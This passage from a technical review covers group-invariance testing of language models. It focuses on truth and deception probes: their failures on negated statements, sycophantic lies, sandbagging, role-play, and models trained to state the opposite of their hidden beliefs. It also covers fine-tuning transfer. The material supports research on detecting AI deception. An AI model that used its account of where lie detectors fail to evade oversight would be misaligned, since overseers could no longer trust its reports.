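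The average log-odds can hide a collapse to a single answer. A model that always answers X with a margin of 8 nats scores +8 for language on Spanish prose and −8 on English code. The average is 0, the same as for a model that weighs both features equally. Reporting the two test combinations separately reveals the difference. So does checking accuracy on new examples of the combinations used in training, where a collapsed model scores 50%.

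The researchers report that people designed the experiments but AI systems carried out most of them, and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. They estimate a chance of around 80% that their overall story is right, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

The biggest concern is the generated passages, which the researchers only spot-checked. A language model asked to combine two features may express one faintly, or add a third without anyone noticing. Some checks are reassuring. Differences in length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and differences in topic 50%, which is no better than guessing. Making the lies blatant also didn't make lying a strong feature. But the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flaw in the passages could affect every model trained on them in the same way. Repeating some of the contests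 with human-written text would be a better check.

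## Testing probes for truth and deception across groups

Probes, which classify texts from a model's activations, suit group-invariance tests well because they take little compute to retrain. An experimenter can record the activations once and reuse them for every probe. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recorded activations for about 45,000 statements in less than two hours on one graphics card.

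People who use probes also need them to work on text unlike the training text. A developer may want to catch a model lying about something nobody can check, but can train a probe only on labelled lies. Anthropic researchers wrote on the company's alignment blog in 2026 that a reliable lie detector would help with many methods of overseeing AI, but that earlier detectors had often failed on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) therefore scores its lie probes on kinds of lie left out of training.

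### Training a linear probe

Most of these probes are linear, meaning that their score is a weighted sum of the activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained theirs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers:

1. Give the model one statement at a time, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. At a chosen layer, record the 4,096 activations at the final full stop. The model processes text from left to right, so this position can draw on the whole statement.
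3. Subtract the average activations of the training statements.
4. Use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict whether a statement is true.

If h is the list of centred activations and w the list of weights, the probe's estimate is

P(true) = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction. For statements about cities, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on 1,116 examples and tested it on 478. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one.

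### From affirmative to negated statements

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that an existing probe trained on affirmative statements failed on versions containing "not". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probe's accuracy fell by roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

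Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that this could be close association, such as that between Paris and France:

| Statement | Correct label | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | False | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | True | No |
| Paris is not in France | False | Yes |

Truth and a match always coincide in affirmative statements but not in negated ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn either one. Training on one group therefore also creates the kind of coincidence described in the previous section.

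Marks and Tegmark found signs of association in the models themselves. The probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement about a city correlates with the statement's truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates "France" as the most likely country. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, then at right angles, and the same in later layers.

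Bürger and colleagues described the pattern with two directions. They approximate the activations a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both groups. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. For the statements in the table, τp is 1 when the city and country match and −1 when they don't, so t_P doesn't simply mark negation.

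We can work out from this what a probe trained on affirmative statements will do. In that group, true and false statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe's direction is roughly t_G + t_P. Negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The probe therefore separates them by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, the result is −3, and the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. If the lengths are equal, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks them correctly. The formula for competing features in the Redwood experiments has the same form. Training on equal numbers of both groups avoids the problem because t_P cancels out, leaving t_G.

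In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements well in both groups, while t_P had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues then built a lie detector based on t_G, trained it on simple factual statements from both groups, and tested it on role-played conversations, such as one in which an estate agent concealed termites from a buyer. It classified 93.8% of the 104 clear-cut replies correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

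### Results at different layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed only layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they did well only from the middle layers onwards.

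The relative strength of the two directions explains this change. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, which was shrinking. This agrees with the formula above, in which the ranking is reversed while t_P is longer than t_G and becomes correct once t_G is longer. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the balance Bürger and colleagues saw at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth.

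In-group accuracy, here the score on affirmative statements, would have given an experimenter no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 7.

Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but a probe that detected only the word "not" would give all negated statements about the same score. Its AUROC on them would be near 0.5. These invented scores for two true and two false statements show the difference:

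| Probe | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | True–false pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 and 1 | −1 and −2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Uninformative | 2 and −2 | 1 and −1 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Inverted | −1 and −2 | 2 and 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0 into 1 but leaves 0.5 unchanged. A probe with an AUROC near 0 therefore separates the two classes almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. Missing knowledge or harder items can't be the main cause of that gap, although either could explain an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing the sign wouldn't fix the probe, because it would then fail on affirmative statements.

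An average over several tests can hide inverted probes, which score below 0.5 AUROC. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* trained a probe on each of three datasets for five models. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset and 0.468 across datasets. The cross-dataset average is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but 11 of the 30 cross-dataset scores were below 0.5.

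### How much depends on the model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute that the failure on negation is a fault of the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, using eight Llama models, and tested them on the negated versions. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
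|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The four kinds of probe did about equally well on the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues concluded that the model mattered more than the design of the probe. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58 even within a group, so the probes depend on something the model learned in pretraining.

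Their standard for success is low, since an AUROC of 0.51 would meet it. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. Some differences between models could therefore reflect how far each model had processed its input by the chosen layer.

Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six open base models before and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Probes trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. For two of them, Laubrock also tested probes trained on affirmative statements. These are their AUROCs on negated statements, calculated from the published sensitivity scores:

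| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 |

The statements and the probe training method were the same in both columns, so the improvement comes from changes in the models. This supports Bao and colleagues' view that the gap depends partly on the model. But the base models' activations already contained information about whether the negated statements were true, and the probes trained on affirmative statements missed it.

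### Other kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) grouped statements by whether their truth was definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these groups worked well on the others. The same probes largely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

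The probes also failed on a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this dataset, a true statement counts as a lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, probably because the labels are reversed. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore doesn't always mean that the model represents truth differently in the two groups.

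A probe trained on all the groups together worked well on every group. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist even when probes trained on a single group don't find them. Azizian and colleagues seem to disagree. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh.

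The two results are compatible, because Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples from every group it was tested on. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven datasets, it also performed nearly as well as the probes trained for each dataset. A direction that works for all known groups may still fail on a new one, so a group-invariance test leaves one group out of training and tests the probe on it.

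Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes, w_A trained on one group and w_B on the other:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Because Σ is the covariance of the test activations, the similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Since w_B ranks those texts almost perfectly, a high correlation nearly guarantees that w_A ranks them well too. The measure also requires labelled examples from the test group, so it can't replace the test.

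Post-training can make transfer worse as well as better. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in two Llama base models. In the post-trained versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Training on one writing style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether deception probes depend on writing style. Kumar told Gemma 3 models of four sizes to answer 1,000 factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes trained on the activations at the end of each answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new answers in the same neutral style.

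Kumar then had the models answer in eight other styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. The probes' average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar suggests that the larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

In a second experiment, Kumar added training answers in four styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic) and tested the probes on the other four. These are the average AUROCs on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers, with the first row calculated from the results of the first experiment:

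| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, neutral training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, neutral plus four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the original failure was due to narrow training data. The added styles helped, even on styles the probes hadn't seen, but they raised the average by only about 0.06. For the 27B model, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and Kumar attributes the difference in the neutral probe's scores between the experiments to this change. The choice of layer therefore seems to have mattered much more than the added styles. The probe with added styles also had more training data, so a control with the same number of extra neutral answers would show how much of the remaining improvement came from variety.

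The probes may also not detect lies at all. In 29% to 41% of the cases where Kumar told a model to lie, it may have given the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these answers almost exactly like successful lies, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000 for both. They evidently detect that the model was told to deceive, and adding styles doesn't separate that instruction from lying.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a related weakness. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character prompt. A probe that mainly detects the prompt has nothing to go on in that case.

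Kumar also tested transfer between three kinds of deception: the instructed false answers, role-play, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
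| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probes that scored 0.15 and 0.22 are partly inverted. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer was the cause by retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the test group, but transfer did not improve on average. The exact figures are doubtful because the average AUROC before retraining is 0.602 in that check and 0.418 in the table above, although both should describe the same probes.

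### Choosing components that transfer

Adding styles requires knowing which features to vary. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead restricted which parts of the activations a probe could use. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, which are perpendicular directions, and kept the 100 along which the activations vary most.

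Researchers trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on three other datasets. In two of these, a simulated trader conceals insider trading, either in a report or when asked about it directly. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

| Probe | Trading, report | Trading, direct question | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
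| Trained on the test group, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The second row shows that the 100 components contain most of the necessary information. To find out which ones transfer, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on the test group. They still trained the probe's weights only on role-play data. With about 15 components for the trading reports and 14 for sandbagging, the AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832, respectively. These scores are an upper limit on what selection can achieve, because choosing the components required labels from the test group.

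They then tried to choose components without those labels. A language model looked at the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to apply to other kinds of deception. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

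Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help. They seem to capture details specific to role-play. The experiment covers one model and one training dataset. The small gain on sandbagging suggests that the method works less well for kinds of deception that are very different from the training data.

### What a gap says about the probe and about the model

A gap shows that the probe's direction doesn't work equally well for both groups. To learn about the model, the experimenter also needs to train a probe on the second group. If that probe does well, the model's activations contain the distinction, and the original probe didn't detect it. This is true of negated statements and most of the deception datasets above.

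If the second probe does badly too, a linear probe can't extract the distinction from those activations. The model may lack the information, or may represent it nonlinearly or at another layer or position. Many results fall between these extremes. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and tested it on similar statements about five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. The difference of 0.25 is a failure to transfer, while the remaining 0.18 below a perfect score of 1 is a limit on what a linear probe can extract at that layer, even with the right training examples.

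If separate probes work well on each group, training one probe on both groups shows whether a single direction can work for both. If it can, the original training data was too narrow. That direction may still depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one in many layers.

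An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the same information in its answers. The base version of Apertus tended to rate false negated statements as more likely to be true than true negated statements, although Laubrock's probes could separate the two perfectly. When Ying and colleagues shifted a model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers. Shifting them along the general truth direction made it slightly less accurate.

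In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie. The detectors generally did better on more capable models, but those based on activations did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

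## Running the test on large pretrained models

A large language model's pretraining data already includes text from both groups, such as sentence pairs with high and low word overlap, and the model can often do the task without any fine-tuning. Even if the experimenter leaves one group out of fine-tuning, the model has still been trained on it. The test therefore measures how fine-tuning on the other group changes abilities the model already has.

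This requires one more measurement, the accuracy of the untuned model on each group, written A(0→t). These accuracies, in percent, are invented:

| Model | Tested on H | Tested on L |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 78 | 66 |
| Trained on H | 90 | 70 |
| Trained on L | 82 | 84 |

The model trained on H has a raw gap of 20 points, but it does 4 points better on L than the untuned model. Training on L itself brings a gain of 18 points. The target-referenced gap is the difference between these two gains:

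A(t→t) − A(s→t) = [A(t→t) − A(0→t)] − [A(s→t) − A(0→t)]

14 = 18 − 4

If the model trained on H had scored 60% on L, its gain would be −6 percentage points, so fine-tuning would have damaged an existing ability. Without the first row, we couldn't tell damage from a lack of progress.

Part of the improvement after training may be unrelated to the task. An untuned model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise, and training on either group would fix that. The experimenter should therefore specify the answer format in the untuned model's prompt.

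### Fine-tuning on one group

The procedure and controls are the same as for smaller models, except that the experimenter also tests the untuned model on both groups and calculates each trained copy's gain over it.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. It replaces a matrix W with W + UV, where U is tall and narrow and V is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, U has 16 columns and V has 16 rows, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for that matrix instead of 16.8 million.

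LoRA and full fine-tuning can be equally accurate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared them on a prompt-safety classification task, with 15 seeds each. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, equivalent within a 1-point margin. An earlier comparison in the same work was inconclusive because LoRA's learning rate was poorly chosen. A better learning rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.88 points and reduced its standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 to 0.65.

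LoRA and full fine-tuning may transfer differently between groups even when they reach the same accuracy on one task. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) measured how training on one task or language changed accuracy on others. The average change was almost the same for both methods, and the individual changes had a correlation of 0.83. But accuracy moved in the same direction under both methods in only about 67% of cases. LoRA is therefore a reasonable substitute for full fine-tuning for averages over many pairs of groups, but a small gain or loss on a single pair may depend on the method.

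Two recent studies ran group tests on models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) used planning problems in which a model must find the shortest time to complete a task when some steps can run in parallel. They wrote the problems in three formats: ordinary English, a graph and Python code. The same method solves all three versions, so the format is irrelevant in the sense used here. They trained each model on 1,364 problems in one format and tested it on 225 problems in every format.

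Models trained on graphs or code did well on new problems in the same format but transferred poorly to English. This was true of three kinds of supervised fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy in the training format, but much of that advantage disappeared in the other formats.

Lin and colleagues conclude that these training methods often teach surface patterns rather than general procedures. Another of their experiments complicates this. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 80 steps of reinforcement learning in different orders and tested it on English problems:

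| Training | Accuracy on English problems |
|---|---|
| 80 steps on English | 69.8% |
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on English | 78.2% |
| 40 steps on English, then 40 on graphs | 43.1% |

Training on graphs helped the model with English later, although graph training alone transferred poorly. A large gap right after training on one group can therefore understate what the model has learned. Starting with graphs didn't really help with supervised fine-tuning, whether full or with LoRA.

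Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, grouped questions by difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 units higher than the question's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the other nine. The experiment follows the design of a group test, except that difficulty is not a surface feature, since no program can compute it from the text alone.

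Kordi and colleagues report the change in accuracy from the untuned model, because the groups differ in difficulty by design and the raw gap between them would be useless. Training helped most on groups similar in difficulty to the training group, and helped less as the difference grew. Sometimes it lowered accuracy below the untuned model's. On one set of reasoning tasks, for example, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones.

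These results are imprecise for the smaller datasets. One dataset of science questions has about 117 questions per group, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Kordi and colleagues also used only one random seed. Training on any group of science questions changed accuracy very little, but they didn't measure accuracy on new questions from the training group, so the models could have learned nothing from the 117 questions or failed to transfer what they learned.

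The amount of training data matters. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on easy examples improved accuracy on easy test questions and reduced it on harder ones. Training on harder examples helped with harder questions only when there was more training data. Experimenters should therefore repeat a group test with at least two training set sizes.

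Public test questions may be in a model's pretraining data. A model that has memorised answers from the left-out group will do well on that group whatever it learned in fine-tuning, so the test may miss a failure to transfer. Using questions written after the model's pretraining cutoff avoids this problem.

### Drawing prompt examples from one group

Fine-tuning is impossible when the experimenter can only send prompts to a model. The experimenter can instead put solved examples into the prompt, all from one group:

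1. Choose a small number of examples from H, with each label equally common.
2. Put them before each test question and measure accuracy on H and L.
3. Do the same with examples from L, with a mixture of both groups, and with no examples.
4. Repeat everything with different examples in different orders.

The 2024 survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* lists accidental patterns that models can pick up from prompt examples, including particular words, writing style and the position of a piece of text. A model also tends to give an answer more often if that answer is more common among the examples. Balancing the labels and changing the order of the examples reduces these effects.

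The result shows how a model uses a few examples, which may differ from what it would learn from thousands during fine-tuning. Examples may also help mainly by showing the answer format. If examples from H improve accuracy on L as much as examples from L do, we can't conclude that the model learned the task from H, because it may have known the task already.

### Comparing groups without training

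An experimenter can also leave the model as it is and compare its accuracy on different examples. A difference between H and L would then reflect both the difficulty of the examples and everything the model learned before the test. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) makes a more informative comparison. Among examples that all have the feature, it tests whether the model does better when the label is the usual one for that feature.

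1. Find the label that most often accompanies the feature in the training data. In SNLI, for example, 2,368 training pairs containing the word "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not.
2. Divide the test examples that have the feature into a usual-label set U and an unusual-label set N.
3. Count the model's correct answers in each set.
4. Calculate how likely U would be to have at least that many if the correct answers were spread over both sets at random.

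This is a permutation test, because it considers every way of rearranging the correct answers. If c is the total number of correct answers and u the number in U, the probability is

p = Σ_{k ≥ u} C(|U|, k) · C(|N|, c − k) / C(|U| + |N|, c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose U has eight examples, all answered correctly, and N has four, of which one is correct. Nine correct answers can fall on twelve examples in 220 ways, and four of those put eight in U, so p = 4/220 = 0.018.

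This comparison can reveal a shortcut that a group test misses, such as the one in the toy shortcut task.

Serrano and colleagues combined about 50 words per label into a single test instead of testing each word separately. They applied it to RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning on SNLI, on pairs of questions that may be duplicates, and on QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With three seeds per dataset, the p-values were at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on the first two datasets and between 0.006 and 0.053 on QNLI.

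They then weighted the training examples to make the labels more equal for thousands of words at once. The evidence of bias became weaker, but p was still at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on SNLI and the duplicate questions. Networks trained from scratch on the weighted data were biased too, so pretraining can't be the only cause. One likely reason for the remaining bias is that the weighting strengthened the association between labels and two-word phrases. In SNLI, the average imbalance for such phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Schwartz and Stanovsky predicted this problem for balanced data.

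The experimenter should report the two accuracies along with the p-value, because a tiny p-value doesn't mean a large effect. The test assumes that examples with unusual labels aren't harder for other reasons, which may be false. Serrano and colleagues suggest that some of these examples are lower quality because of how the data was collected. The test also requires knowing which label is usual. For a model with secret training data, the experimenter has to guess this from public datasets.

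### Model size and length of training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, studied how model size and training length affect reliance on word overlap. They fine-tuned models on all of MNLI and tested them on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They measured reliance on overlap as accuracy on entailed pairs minus accuracy on non-entailed pairs. The figures are percentages, each the median of six runs, so the reported difference doesn't always exactly match the difference between the two accuracies shown. The last column is calculated from those two accuracies.

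| Model | Epochs | Entailed | Not entailed | Difference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
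| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points between the first and sixth epochs, so it barely reflected these changes.

The difference can be misleading. For BERT-base, it fell by 75 points but average accuracy rose by only about 2, because the model had stopped answering "entailment" to nearly everything without learning to tell the pairs apart. RoBERTa-large did learn to tell them apart.

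The improvement was much smaller on PAWS, a set of question pairs that use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, such as whether a bad person can become good and whether a good person can become bad. After six epochs of training on ordinary question pairs, RoBERTa-large recognised only 23.9% of the pairs with different meanings. On a set of 365 questions about short passages, a larger model was better at recognising unanswerable questions, but longer training hardly helped.

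Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage of larger models comes from pretraining. Larger models were 15% to 33% better than smaller ones at predicting the words of improbable sentences, but only 4% to 8% better on probable ones. Larger models may therefore learn more from rare examples.

The training data included high-overlap pairs that are not entailed, so this wasn't a group test, and larger models had exceptions to learn from. In the group tests by Lin and Kordi, where training left out whole groups, larger models were more accurate overall but didn't transfer better. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps models learn from a few counterexamples but doesn't remove the need for them. None of these experiments covers the largest current models. Lin and colleagues left out larger models because they already did reasonably well on the planning problems without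 training, which would also leave little room for a gain.

The June 2026 study by Rizwan and colleagues shows that overlap still affects much newer models. Instruction tuning hardly changed its influence in the first half of a model's layers, though it helped in later ones. Models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, trained specifically to represent meaning, were nearly perfect when the misleading sentence named a different person or place, but did much worse when it changed only a color or who did what to whom.

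This has practical effects. BERTScore, a tool that grades summaries by comparing model representations, rated a misleading text with similar words at least as highly as the correct summary in 64% of cases. In another experiment, Rizwan and colleagues edited a single fact stored in a model and tested it on unrelated prompts. Its most likely next word changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like the edited fact and 49.3% of those worded differently.

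These results don't contradict those of Bandel and colleagues, since a model can answer correctly despite such representations. But they are a reason to think overlap may still affect large models, especially in systems that compare representations directly.

### Differences between pretraining runs

The 278 models that Yang and Park trained show why a result for one pretrained model may not hold for another. They pretrained each model on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by code numbers and never gave their coordinates. They freely combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, so every model was trained on both groups together.

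Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training problems, either all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test problems mixed the two. This is a group test in which the feature is whether a problem mixes regions, though they ran it in only one direction, from unmixed to mixed problems.

Nearly all the models learned the training problems, with a median accuracy of 89% on new problems of the same kind. On mixed problems, 216 of the 278 scored no higher than 20.5%, a level that models can reach without relating the two regions. Only 15 scored 30% or more. Seeing both groups together in pretraining therefore did not guarantee transfer. It did seem necessary, because none of 30 runs whose pretraining kept the regions apart scored above 20.5%.

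The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other and predicted transfer poorly. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 of the models with ten seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy on mixed problems. In an experiment with seven models, it accounted for 90%.

The cause seems to be how each model represents the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, adding the cities' true coordinates to the model's activations raised accuracy on mixed problems from 17% to 90%, while adding shuffled coordinates had no effect. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representations raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%, but training them to imitate its outputs didn't help.

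Pythia, a family of real language models, shows similar but smaller variation. Yang and Park trained Pythia models on which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. They then asked which country a person lived in, using only people for whom the models had not been trained to combine the two facts. Ten models with 160 million parameters scored between 21% and 32%, and ten with 410 million scored between 30% and 54%. Nobody knows how much the largest models would vary, because pretraining them repeatedly is too expensive.

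A developer who plans to use one particular model only needs to test that model, but a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about a type of model or a training method needs to test several pretrained models. More fine-tuning seeds make the result for one model more precise, but they can't show whether that model is typical. Someone who tested just one of the 278 models would have had a 78% chance of picking one with no clear transfer, and could have wrongly concluded that this kind of model can't do the task. Public collections such as Pythia and the MultiBERTs make it practical to repeat the test on several small models. For large models, the best available check is to test models from several developers, although these differ in more than their seeds.

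### Evidence from post-training

Developers now train models on whole answers as well as labels, and accidental patterns can affect this training too. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues compared three training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. DPO trains it to prefer the better of two answers, and KTO trains it on answers marked good or bad.

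Shuieh and colleagues put an accidental pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one mathematics dataset, for example, the correct answers in the affected examples were always between 1 and 5. This is a test of correlation in mixed data and not a group test, because the training data contained examples with and without the pattern. These are average accuracies over the three models, in percent:

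| Pattern in the training data | Method | 10% affected | 90% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | Supervised | 53.8 | 64.3 |
| | DPO | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| | KTO | 80.0 | 75.1 |
| Questions about a passage: answer late in the passage | Supervised | 43.9 | 32.0 |
| | DPO | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| | KTO | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| Questions about a passage: answer always "no answer" | Supervised | 46.5 | 10.8 |
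| | DPO | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| | KTO | 30.7 | 20.0 |

Increasing the amount of affected data sometimes did a lot of harm and sometimes none. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in mathematics and that supervised fine-tuning is better for answering questions about passages.

The methods also differed in how much they trained the models. Supervised fine-tuning ran for three epochs and the other methods for one, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high as theirs. DPO may look robust only because it changed the models less. The accuracy of the untuned models would help settle this, but the results don't include it.

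In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on several types of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work. Each type had its own sentence pattern, meaning a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts in the patterns of other types. This is the design in which two features coincide in training but not in the test. It isn't a group test, because the training data included every type of fact and every pattern.

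| Model size | Usual pattern | Pattern from another type |
|---|---|---|
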